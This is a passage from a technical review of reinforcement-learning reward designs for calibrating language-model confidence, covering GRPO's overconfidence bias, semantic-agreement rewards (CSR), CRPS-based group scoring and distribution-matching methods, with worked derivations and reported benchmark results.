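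|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

In the simulation, GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. This problem did not show up in accuracy, since all four algorithms scored 0.75 on the simulated events and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR task. In the CRISPR experiment, Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO at the same late checkpoint as the others, although its validation reward had begun to fall early. The figure of 0.292 therefore describes GRPO late in training, and an earlier checkpoint might have given a better one.

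A group of two forecasts is enough to show the cause. Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model samples the forecasts 0.7 and 0.9:

- If the event happens, the rewards are ln 0.7 = −0.36 and ln 0.9 = −0.11. The forecast of 0.9 is 0.13 above the group's average.
- If it doesn't happen, the rewards are ln 0.3 = −1.20 and ln 0.1 = −2.30. The forecast of 0.9 is 0.55 below the average.

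Without the division, the average credit for 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.55 = −0.08, and training moves towards 0.7, as it should. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so dividing by it turns the credit for 0.9 into +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. The average credit for 0.9 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves towards the overconfident forecast. The division removes the size of the loss when the event doesn't happen, which is what makes the log score proper.

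In larger groups, the division distorts the sizes but doesn't erase them. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average credit weights the two possible outcomes by 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, where σ₁ is the typical standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights are equal and do no harm. As the forecasts concentrate above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence counts for less. This raises the forecasts, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ further. They found the same pattern in the credits with the Brier score as the reward, though they did not train a model on it.

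The division also pushes a calibrated model towards overconfidence when the reward is c(a) − p(a). Suppose the model is calibrated at 70/30, and a group of ten rollouts contains seven As and three Bs. Before the division, each A gets a credit of 0.18 when A is right and −0.42 when B is right. These average 0.7 × 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.42 = 0, so x doesn't change. After the division, the credits are 0.65 and −0.65, which average +0.26 and push x upwards. A 0/1 reward would give exactly the same credits after the division. Gan and colleagues leave the division out because, with two options, the divided credits no longer depend on how far the stated probability is from the outcome.

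### Confidence after a chain of thought

Most RLVR uses the 0/1 reward, which has no calibrated optimum for an update rule to spoil. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's cloud division AWS, measured what this means for classification. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and separately on 500 examples from a content moderation dataset. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the answer directly. The other learned by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and reasoned first. Confidence was the probability of the token that states the decision. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy and ECE in percentage points were as follows:

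| Training | 1.7B: accuracy | ECE | 4B: accuracy | ECE | 8B: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.9 | 77.0 | 21.0 | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Supervised | 68.6 | 7.4 | 79.1 | 8.8 | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 73.7 | 24.4 | 81.8 | 17.0 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 73.7 | 16.0 | 79.2 | 12.9 | 82.4 | 10.6 |

GRPO lowered ECE a little, but only because the models became more accurate. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence, and this sum was between 97 and 99 points both before and after GRPO.

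Yaldiz and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the role of the decision token. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in 95% to 99.9% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a response's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, taken from another question. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision's probability was still close to 1. The reasoning settles the decision before the model writes it, so the token's probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer.

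They conclude that reinforcement learning cannot fix the calibration, because the model does not produce any less-confident responses to reinforce. This holds for the confidence they measure, which is the probability of the decision token within a response. The distribution of answers across responses could still be spread out. For example, 45 of the 64 responses could reason their way to A and 19 to B, each with a decision token at 0.99, and c(a) − p(a) could act on that 70/30 split. They did not report how often the sampled decisions agreed.

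Their remedy applies the GRPO loss to every token except the decision token, which gets a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.001. The target is probability 1 for the chosen option if the decision is right, and equal probability for every option if it is wrong. They chose equal probabilities so that training wouldn't push the chosen option's probability below the others and make the decision contradict the reasoning.

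This loss isn't a proper score, although it comes close when there are two options. Suppose the reasoning points to A, which is right 70% of the time. With two options, the average target for A is 0.85 when the model samples A and 0.35 when it samples B. The model's probability of A, x, settles where it equals the average target, so x = 0.85x + 0.35(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7. With four options, where the other three are each right 10% of the time, the same calculation gives x = 0.5, so the model would be underconfident.

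The loss reduced ECE but did not eliminate it. On the two-option moderation data, where the optimum is calibrated, ECE was 11–12 points under GRPO and 7–9 under the new loss, so training evidently stopped short of the optimum. Supervised fine-tuning reached 4–5. On OpenBookQA, which none of the models had trained on, the new loss gave the two larger models a lower ECE than supervised training did (1.9 and 1.8 points against 4.8 and 4.3). Accuracy was usually close to that of GRPO, but the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to the level of supervised training. The supervised and GRPO models also differ in more than their training objective, because only the GRPO models reason before they answer.

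### Noise from single outcomes

A proper reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, but a single outcome is weak evidence of that probability. If a team wins 70% of the time from a given position, the expected Brier penalty for a forecast of 0.70 is only 0.0025 lower than for a forecast of 0.75. In any one game, the 0.75 forecast scores 0.0275 better if the team wins and 0.0725 worse if it loses. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.046, about 18 times its mean, so it takes more than 1,300 games for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

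In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) ran into this problem when they trained a language model to forecast the winner of American football games after each play, with the betting market as a reference. Rewarding forecasts with their Brier score against the actual result failed. They attribute this to the single result being a noisy target and to the policy gradient corrupting the model's chain of thought.

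They made two changes. The first replaced the game's result with the share of past games that a team won from a similar state. In the example above, a forecast of 0.75 then always scores 0.0025 worse than 0.70, whoever wins, which removes the noise. The second kept the gradient away from the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning first or by masking the reasoning tokens in the update. When it forecast without reasoning, a model of 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger model that had no special training.

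The accuracy of the win rate depends on how game states are grouped, since coarse groups hide real differences between games and fine groups contain too few past games. A simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model, so the language model had apparently learned no more about winning than such a table can give. The method also needs many past events of the same kind, so it suits football better than questions such as whether a particular law will pass.

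A model can sometimes learn calibrated forecasts from single outcomes. Each of Bereket and Leskovec's CRISPR results was also one noisy observation, and their model reasoned before forecasting, yet its ECE was 0.04 with each of the three sound update rules. They add that calibrated forecasts do not show that the reasoning behind them handles uncertainty rigorously.

### Scoring a group of numerical answers

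When the answer is a number, requiring an exact match is too strict, so a common reward is the negative squared error of each sampled number. Like the 0/1 reward, this removes spread even when the outcome is uncertain, because its expected value is highest when every sample equals the mean of the possible outcomes.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, score samples as a group. The group's reward is half the average distance between the samples minus their average distance from the true value y, which rewards samples for being spread out and close to y. Each sample then receives the group's reward minus the reward the group would have had without it.

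They illustrate this with a target of 5 and the samples 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to the target is 2 and half the average distance between samples is 1.11, so the group's reward is −0.89. The reward would be −1.25 without the 8, −1.25 without the 4 and −1 without the 3, so the credits are 0.36 for the 8, 0.36 for the 4 and 0.11 for the 3. Squared error would penalize the 8 most, with scores of −9 for the 8, −4 for the 3 and −1 for the 4. Under the group score, the 8 gets high credit because it is the only sample above the target, while the 3 gets little because it adds little to the 4.

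The reward is a finite-sample version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) defines the CRPS as E|Y − y| − ½E|Y − Y′|, where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast, and classes it as strictly proper. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for predicting whether the value will fall below a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) extends the expectation form to several dimensions and notes that its second term prevents a model from reaching the minimum by collapsing to a single prediction.

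Park and colleagues' version is not quite proper, because they average the distances over all K² pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself at distance zero. On average this multiplies the reward for spread by (K − 1)/K. Subtracting the reward of the group without the sample doesn't correct the error, because that amount doesn't depend on the sample and so leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is highest when the model answers 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2K/(K − 1), which is 0.72 for the 12 samples they use, 0.77 for four and 0.9 for two. The bias towards concentration is small with 12 samples, and averaging over pairs of different samples would remove it. A GRPO implementation that then divided the credits by their standard deviation could bring back a much larger bias.

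They tested the reward on simulated data, on predicting the speed and memory use of code, and on three chemical properties of molecules, and report better calibration than with supervised fine-tuning or squared-error rewards. Accuracy did not fall. With 32 samples averaged per question, the rank correlation between predicted and actual running time was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.60 for squared error. For memory use it was 0.96, compared with 0.93 and 0.92. Errors on the molecular tasks were also the lowest among the trained versions of the same model, though the margin on one task was negligible (0.871 against 0.878). A specialized model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure did better on all three.

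## Rewarding correct answers for agreeing and wrong answers for disagreeing

The reward c(a) − p(a) decreases as an answer becomes more common, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), the reward decreases with frequency only for wrong answers and increases with frequency for right ones. The aim is to make samples agree on questions the model can answer and differ on questions it can't, so that semantic entropy distinguishes the two kinds of question.

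### How CSR scores a group of answers

CSR needs no extra samples because it uses the eight rollouts that GRPO already draws for each question. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, judges whether each answer matches the reference answer and whether the two answers in each of the 28 pairs mean the same thing. A rollout's agreement is the share of the other seven rollouts that give the same answer. Its agreement reward is this share if the answer is right, and 1 minus this share if it is wrong. The full reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the agreement reward times a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

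Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the eight rollouts answer Canberra three times, Sydney three times, and Melbourne and Perth once each. Each Canberra rollout agrees with two of its seven siblings, so its agreement reward is 2/7, or 0.29. Each Sydney rollout also agrees with two of seven, but it is wrong, so it earns the fraction that disagree, which is 5/7, or 0.71. The Melbourne and Perth rollouts agree with none of their siblings and earn 1. The table gives each rollout's credit before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

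| Answer | Rollouts | Agreement reward | Credit, 0/1 reward | Credit, agreement reward alone | Credit, CSR at weight 0.8 | Credit, CSR at weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.29 | +0.63 | −0.34 | +0.35 | +0.22 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.71 | −0.38 | +0.09 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Melbourne, Perth | 1 each | 1.00 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The 0/1 reward penalizes every wrong answer equally. At its starting weight, CSR penalizes the repeated wrong answer about four times as much as the isolated ones, which is what Yu and colleagues want. But at the final weight, Melbourne and Perth get positive credit, so training makes them more likely.

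### Why the agreement reward fails alone

Yu and colleagues show that if a fraction α of the rollouts in a group is right, the average agreement reward is α times the mean agreement of the right rollouts, plus (1 − α) times one minus the mean agreement of the wrong ones. In the example this is 0.375 × 0.286 + 0.625 × 0.829 = 0.625. When few rollouts are right, the second term dominates and the reward is highest if all the answers differ. When nearly all are right, the first term dominates and the reward is highest if they all agree. Neither term rewards the model for switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

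In the paper's example, a group has one right rollout and seven different wrong ones, and the right rollout earns 0 while each wrong one earns 1. The same problem occurs in every group that contains both right and wrong answers. If m of the eight rollouts are right, each of them earns (m − 1)/7. If w rollouts share a wrong answer, each of them earns (8 − w)/7, which is at least m/7 because m + w is at most 8. Every wrong rollout therefore earns more than every right one, so in these groups the agreement reward alone always pushes the model away from the correct answer.

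When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the agreement reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 0.19 to about 0.03 within 2,000 training questions. AUROC then swung between 0.84 and 0.99, but those figures mean little because so few correct answers were left to rank.

Adding the 0/1 reward makes right answers score higher than wrong ones again, as long as the weight is below 7/(9 − m − w). This limit is lowest, at 1, when the right answer and the wrong answer each appear only once. Yu and colleagues start the weight at 0.8 to stay under this limit, because isolated right answers are common early in training. The later rise to 1.2 seems to matter little. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ECE ended at 0.115 with their S-shaped schedule, 0.118 with a constant weight of 1 and 0.125 with a linear rise.

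### Where the reward settles

Yu and colleagues do not ask whether their reward is proper, and the derivation that follows is not theirs. It assumes a weight of 1, credits without the division by the standard deviation, and one right answer per question. Take an answer that the model gives with frequency p and that has a probability b of being right. It earns 1 + p if it is right and 1 − p if it is wrong, so on average it earns

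b(1 + p) + (1 − b)(1 − p) = 1 + p(2b − 1).

If b is above one half, the answer earns more than 1, while every competing answer earns at most 1. Training therefore raises the answer's frequency until the model gives no other. If no answer has a b above one half, each earns less as it becomes more common, and the frequencies settle where all the answers earn the same. This happens when p is proportional to 1/(1 − 2b). If three answers have b equal to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then 1/(1 − 2b) is 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the model gives them with frequencies 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and each earns 0.9.

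The reward is therefore not proper. In the 70/30 class, CSR trains the model to always answer A, as the 0/1 reward does. The two rewards are equivalent on any question with only two possible answers, apart from a small effect of group size. If A is right and has a share x of the samples, each A rollout gets an agreement reward of x, and each B rollout gets 1 − (1 − x), which is also x. Adding the same number to every rollout's reward doesn't change the credit each one gets.

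This happens because Yu and colleagues score each pair of rollouts separately. They start with cross-entropy, which is the log score, and apply it to each pair, treating agreement as a forecast of 1 that the rollout is right and disagreement as a forecast of 0. Such a forecast either matches the outcome or misses it, so the sum over pairs reduces to a count of matches. The expected count is linear in p, with slope 2b − 1, so it is highest at one end of p's range. Taking the log score of the average agreement, instead of averaging the log scores of the pairs, would have kept the curvature that makes the rule proper.

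The table shows how this affects confidence on three classes of question. It gives how often the model produces its most common answer once training with each reward has converged.

| Probabilities that the possible answers are right | 0/1 reward | CSR, weight 1 | c(a) − p(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the three classes are equally common and confidence is the frequency of the most common answer, ECE is 0.37 for the 0/1 reward, 0.20 for CSR and 0 for c(a) − p(a). AUROC for the same three rewards is 0.50, 0.67 and 0.74. CSR improves discrimination because it separates questions on which the model has a better-than-even answer from those on which it doesn't. But it can't separate a 60% answer from a 90% one, and it makes the model overconfident about both.

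This reward can lower accuracy. By the same formula, an answer that is certainly wrong (b = 0) receives 1 − p, which is close to 1 if the model rarely gives it. Suppose the model can also give ten such answers to the question in the last row. The frequencies then settle at 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 for the three plausible answers and 0.05 for each of the ten certainly wrong ones, which together make up half the samples. Accuracy falls to 17.5%, compared with 40% for always giving the best answer. A weight below 1 reduces this effect because it gives plausible answers an advantage, and a weight above 1 makes it worse.

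These settling points indicate the direction of training more than its result, because Yu and colleagues train for only 2,500 steps, penalize movement away from the starting model, and divide the credits by the group's standard deviation. In very large groups, the division would lower the frequency of the best answer in the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 case from 0.5 to about 0.41. With two possible answers, even with the division, the model would still end up always giving the one with a b above one half.

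### What training changed

Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They tested the models on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, MS MARCO (web-search questions) and NQ-Open (open-domain questions). The models answered without supporting passages.

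They compared CSR with the untrained model, with RLVR, and with two methods that train a model to state its confidence in the response, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR. For the first three, they sampled 16 answers per question at temperature 0.7 and took confidence from the semantic entropy. On Llama and HotpotQA the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.705 |
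| RLVR | 0.308 | 0.257 | 0.809 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.257 | 0.176 | 0.832 |
| RLCR | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| CSR | 0.270 | 0.098 | 0.913 |

CSR cut ECE to a third of its starting value, while RLVR barely reduced it. The price was almost four points of accuracy compared with RLVR. Averaged over the four test sets, CSR also had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on every model:

| Training | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Qwen: ECE | AUROC | Mistral: ECE | AUROC |
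|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| RLVR | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

Yu and colleagues ran each training once and report no error bars, citing the resources needed to repeat it. The advantage over RLVR is 0.08 to 0.15 in ECE, which is probably too large to be noise. The advantage over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral is 0.003 in both measures and could easily be noise. Rewarding Doubt is still worse there in another respect, because the Mistral model trained with it declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions.

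The results also held for two larger models. On Qwen3-32B, average ECE was 0.130 with CSR, against 0.196 without training and 0.187 with RLVR. On Qwen3-14B, the usual weights lowered ECE but also reduced accuracy, so Yu and colleagues used weights between 0.5 and 0.7 instead. The derivation above predicts that a lower weight would help, because it makes implausible answers less rewarding.

One NQ-Open question asks who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. No version of Llama gave the reference answer, Justice Harlan. The untrained model named the comedian George Carlin in ten of 16 samples and three other people in the other six, for a confidence of 0.35. After RLVR, all 16 samples named Carlin, and confidence rose to 1. After CSR, the samples named 11 different people, eight of whom were absent from the untrained model's samples, and confidence fell to 0.11. Yu and colleagues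 chose this single example, but it is what one would expect from a reward that favors unusual wrong answers.

CSR also nearly eliminated refusals. The untrained Llama model declined to answer in 12.6% of its HotpotQA samples, the RLVR version in 5.3% and the CSR version in 0.1%. Refusals count as wrong and probably count as agreeing with each other, so a model that often says it doesn't know would be penalized like one that keeps repeating a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues intend the user, or a program, to withhold an answer when the samples disagree. A user who draws only one sample can't tell whether the model is guessing.

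### How much of the gain depends on the measurement

The baselines that state their confidence are at a disadvantage in this comparison. Yu and colleagues scored them on a single answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, but scored CSR on 16 samples. RLCR also trains with supporting passages in the prompt but answered without them in the main test. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because RLCR writes out its reasoning and used 785 tokens per question on Llama, more than the 664 that CSR used for all 16 short answers.

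The definition of a correct question also differs. For sampled methods, AUROC counts a question as correct if at least half of its 16 answers are right. A question with scattered answers can't meet this condition even if its most common answer is right, so the definition itself creates part of the link between low agreement and a "wrong" label. The same definition applies to the untrained model, RLVR and CSR, so their AUROCs can still be compared with each other, but not directly with that of a method scored on one answer. Scoring the most common answer to each question would better reflect how a user would use the samples.

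A more practical test is to drop the questions the model is least confident about and measure accuracy on the rest. Averaged over every possible cut-off and all four datasets, this accuracy was 0.636 with CSR and 0.622 with RLVR on Llama, 0.555 and 0.507 on Qwen, and 0.639 and 0.599 on Mistral. For Llama on HotpotQA, CSR scored only 0.506 to RLVR's 0.502 despite an AUROC ten points higher, because RLVR's higher accuracy before any questions were dropped nearly made up for its worse ranking.

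Yu and colleagues also checked whether the gain depends on semantic entropy by applying four other estimators, not used in training, to the same samples. One, Semantic Density, weights the distinct answers by their probability. The other three measure word overlap between answers and combine the results by a simple average, a Bayesian formula or a random forest, a classifier fitted to labeled examples. CSR beat both the untrained model and RLVR in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was ECE on Llama with the random forest, where the untrained model had 0.029 and CSR 0.031.

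With the random forest, the untrained models had average ECEs of 0.029 (Llama), 0.115 (Qwen) and 0.039 (Mistral). The Llama and Mistral figures are far below the 0.108 and 0.130 that CSR reached with semantic entropy. A developer with labeled questions can therefore correct most of the miscalibration of those two models without changing them. However, fitting an estimator did not replace CSR's improvement in ranking, since AUROC with the random forest was still 0.04 to 0.12 higher after CSR than before training. This agrees with the derivation, which suggests that CSR mainly improves discrimination.

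CSR's advantage over RLVR nearly disappears when the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Yu and colleagues retrained Qwen with the supporting passages in the prompt and tested it on HotpotQA and two other datasets that require several steps of reasoning. Average ECE was 0.085 with CSR and 0.094 with RLVR, and AUROC was 0.789 with CSR and 0.780 with RLVR. With the passages, accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.77 with CSR and 0.78 with RLVR, so the model more often has an answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, and on such questions the two rewards push the model in the same direction.

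All the tests used short answers. Long answers or code would need a judge that can tell whether two long outputs are equivalent. Judging also took a third of the training time in one run that Yu and colleagues timed. When they replaced the judge that compares pairs of answers with a word-overlap threshold, average ECE changed by at most 0.01, but AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. The loss was largest on MS MARCO, where Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.15. Answers in that dataset are full sentences, and two paraphrases may share few words.

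### Why not ask the model for its confidence

CSR's main argument against stated confidence is that it varies between answers with the same meaning. Yu and colleagues trained Llama with RLCR and sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. For one question, three responses gave the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", with different confidences. Across all the questions, confidence also varied widely among responses that meant the same thing. Even when the answer was fixed, the model gave substantial probability to several confidence values.

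*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence in an answer is a belief about the world, so two wordings of the same answer must get the same confidence. A score that depends on the wording can't represent a coherent probability. A score that counts how many rollouts fall in each group of equivalent answers meets this requirement automatically, though the paper doesn't treat this as evidence that counting is the better method. The guarantee covers only the wording of answers, so the answer distribution may still change if a user rewords the question.

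Models without calibration training have the same problem. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. That probability changed with how they wrote a correct answer, differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and favored the model's own wrong answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the wording of the request for confidence, which moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models are more stable across such prompts, so tests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters may overstate the problem for the best current models.

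The alternatives to stated confidence have weaknesses too. Kim and Kang found that the probability of the answer's tokens depends strongly on the text before the answer. For the same answers, its AUROC was 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced them. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702. Agreement among samples misses errors that the model repeats. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, agreement with three extra samples was the weakest signal for both models tested. All three extra samples agreed with four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet.

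CSR targets these repeated errors by penalizing wrong answers that agree with each other. The penalty can work only on questions that resemble the training questions, and only if the model has some internal sign that it is likely to be wrong. If the model can't distinguish a misconception from knowledge, training can't make its answers vary on the misconception without also making them vary on what it knows. Averaging stated confidence over several responses would remove some of its variation, but Yu and colleagues did not test RLCR that way.

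### Weighting questions by how varied their answers are

Some methods use disagreement to decide how much to learn from each question, instead of which answers to reward. This is most needed when there are no reference answers, and training often treats the most common answer in the group as correct. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, show how this goes wrong when a model trains on unlabeled test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and tracked the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster than in training with the true answers, because the model could earn the reward just by agreeing with itself. Once the share reached its ceiling, accuracy stopped improving.

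EMPO, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), rewards agreement even more directly. Each response's reward is the probability of its answer group, whether or not the answer is correct. To limit the harm from this, EMPO drops questions whose answer entropy is very low, because there is little left to learn from them, or very high, because the responses are too scattered to give a useful signal.

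Yang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of questions with few distinct answers. If a question's count of distinct answers is at most a tenth of the number of rollouts, they multiply its credits by e^count divided by the sum of e^count over all questions in the batch. With 32 rollouts, this applies to questions with three or fewer distinct answers, though it has no effect on questions with only one, whose credits are already zero. In a batch of two questions, one with two distinct answers and one with six, the first would get a weight of 0.02 and the second would keep its full weight.

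The full method also uses the model's internal confidence to choose the presumed correct answer. With this method, the share of the most common answer rose more slowly and leveled off lower than with plain voting. The penalty alone raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of five models, and accuracy fell on some individual tests. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether agreement became a better guide to correctness.

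Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, use the opposite weighting. They shrink the credits on questions with high semantic entropy, reasoning that scattered answers suggest a problem beyond the model's ability, where large updates may fit noise. They report higher accuracy on mathematics tests. They keep full-size updates for questions where one answer already dominates, whereas Yang and colleagues reduce the updates on those questions.

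Both weightings are positive, so they change the size of each question's gradient but not its direction. On the 70/30 class, for example, the 0/1 reward's gradient still favors always answering A after it is multiplied by 0.02. Down-weighting questions with few distinct answers can therefore delay collapse, and may avoid it if training stops early, but the reward still doesn't favor answering A 70% of the time.

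## Training samples to match a specified distribution

Distribution matching trains a model to produce each kind of output at a frequency the developer chooses. The target frequencies may be the odds that a user states in the prompt, an even split among the options, or a distribution computed from a reward. Weighting questions by how varied their answers are can slow collapse, but only distribution matching sets a level of variety at which training should stop. Since training only copies the target, the spread of the samples reflects the chance of error only if the target does.

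### From a divergence to a reward

*MaD-RL*, a method from Meta (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), assigns each response to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the language of a solution. P(z) is the model's probability of producing category z, and T(z) is the target probability. A divergence D between P and T is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

The reward for a response in category z is R(z) = −∂D/∂P(z), which is minus the rate at which D changes with P(z). The model samples z with probability P(z), and this factor cancels as it did for the Brier score, so the average update is Σ R(z)∇P(z). This sum equals −∇D, so training reduces the divergence. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

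Kulkarni and colleagues compare four divergences between the target distribution T and the model's distribution P. Squared error sums the squared differences between the two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio of the two distributions, weighted by T in forward KL and by P in reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of T and P from their midpoint M = (T + P)/2. The last two columns give the reward for a category that the model produces 1% of the time, first when the target is 25% and then when it is zero.

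| Divergence | D | Reward | T = 0.25, P = 0.01 | T = 0, P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ½Σ(P − T)² | T − P | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Forward KL | ΣT ln(T/P) | T/P − 1 | 24 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | ΣP ln(P/T) | ln T − ln P | 3.2 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ΣT ln(T/M) + ½ΣP ln(P/M) | ½(ln M − ln P) | 1.3 | −0.35 |

The rules differ most for rare categories. Under squared error, a category that has fallen to 1% of samples earns a reward of only 0.24 when it appears, so training does little to bring it back. Forward KL compensates with a reward a hundred times larger. For a category that should not appear at all, the squared-error penalty shrinks as the category becomes rare, while the reverse KL penalty is infinite. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore replace the zeros in the target with a small positive number when they use reverse KL.

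In training, P(z) is unknown and is estimated as the category's share of the rollout group, which removes much of forward KL's advantage. A category that appears once among eight rollouts has a share of 0.125, so its reward is 0.25/0.125 − 1 = 1 instead of 24. With 32 rollouts, the reward could reach 7. Estimating P from a small group also biases the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards, because they aren't linear in P.

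The squared-error rule replaces the correctness term c(a) in the reward c(a) − p(a) with a target frequency. Its best-known special case is GAPO (Anschel et al., 2025), which sets the target to 1/K for each of K valid options.

### Why one score for the whole group gives no signal

The second method addresses a model's failure to sample from a distribution it can describe correctly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. For five of six families of distributions, it could correctly state the family and parameters in at least 90% of cases, yet its samples were far from the distribution it had just described.

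No sampling temperature could correct the coin flips, because lowering the temperature pushes the probability of heads towards 1 and raising it pushes the probability towards 0.5. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the known answer to choose the best temperature for each target, they removed only 19% of the error on families not used in training.

GRPO can't train a model to match a target distribution if the only reward is a single score for how well the group's frequencies match the target. All the rollouts get the same reward, so each one's credit is zero, regardless of how good the score is or which divergence produced it.

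Arabi and colleagues tried to fix the group score by sampling 256 rollouts per prompt, splitting them into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. The credits were no longer zero, but they took at most four values per prompt, and a rollout with a badly overproduced answer received the same credit as the rest of its subgroup. The objective was also slightly wrong, because 64 draws from a perfect sampler don't reproduce the target exactly. The reward therefore penalizes even the right distribution, and for some targets it is higher for a model that never produces the rarest outcomes. On most of the training targets, the error was about the same at the end of training as at the start.

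Their solution, the witness advantage, scores each rollout by its own outcome. It comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions whose "witness" function shows where they differ. When outcomes either match exactly or not at all, the squared distance is Σ(P − T)² and the witness is P − T, where P is an outcome's probability under the model and T is its target probability. Each rollout's reward is 2(T − F), where F is the share of the other rollouts that have the same outcome. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the squared-error rule with each rollout left out of its own count.

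The change matters because a rollout always matches itself. If the model produces an outcome 25% of the time, that outcome makes up, on average, 25% of the seven other rollouts in a group of eight. Including a rollout that has the outcome raises the average share across all eight to (1 + 7 × 0.25)/8 = 0.34. The extra 1/8 is the same for every rollout, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But the frequency among the other seven is still multiplied by 7/8, which makes the penalty for repeating an outcome too weak relative to the target and moves the model towards the target's most common outcomes.

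### Eight rollouts against a target

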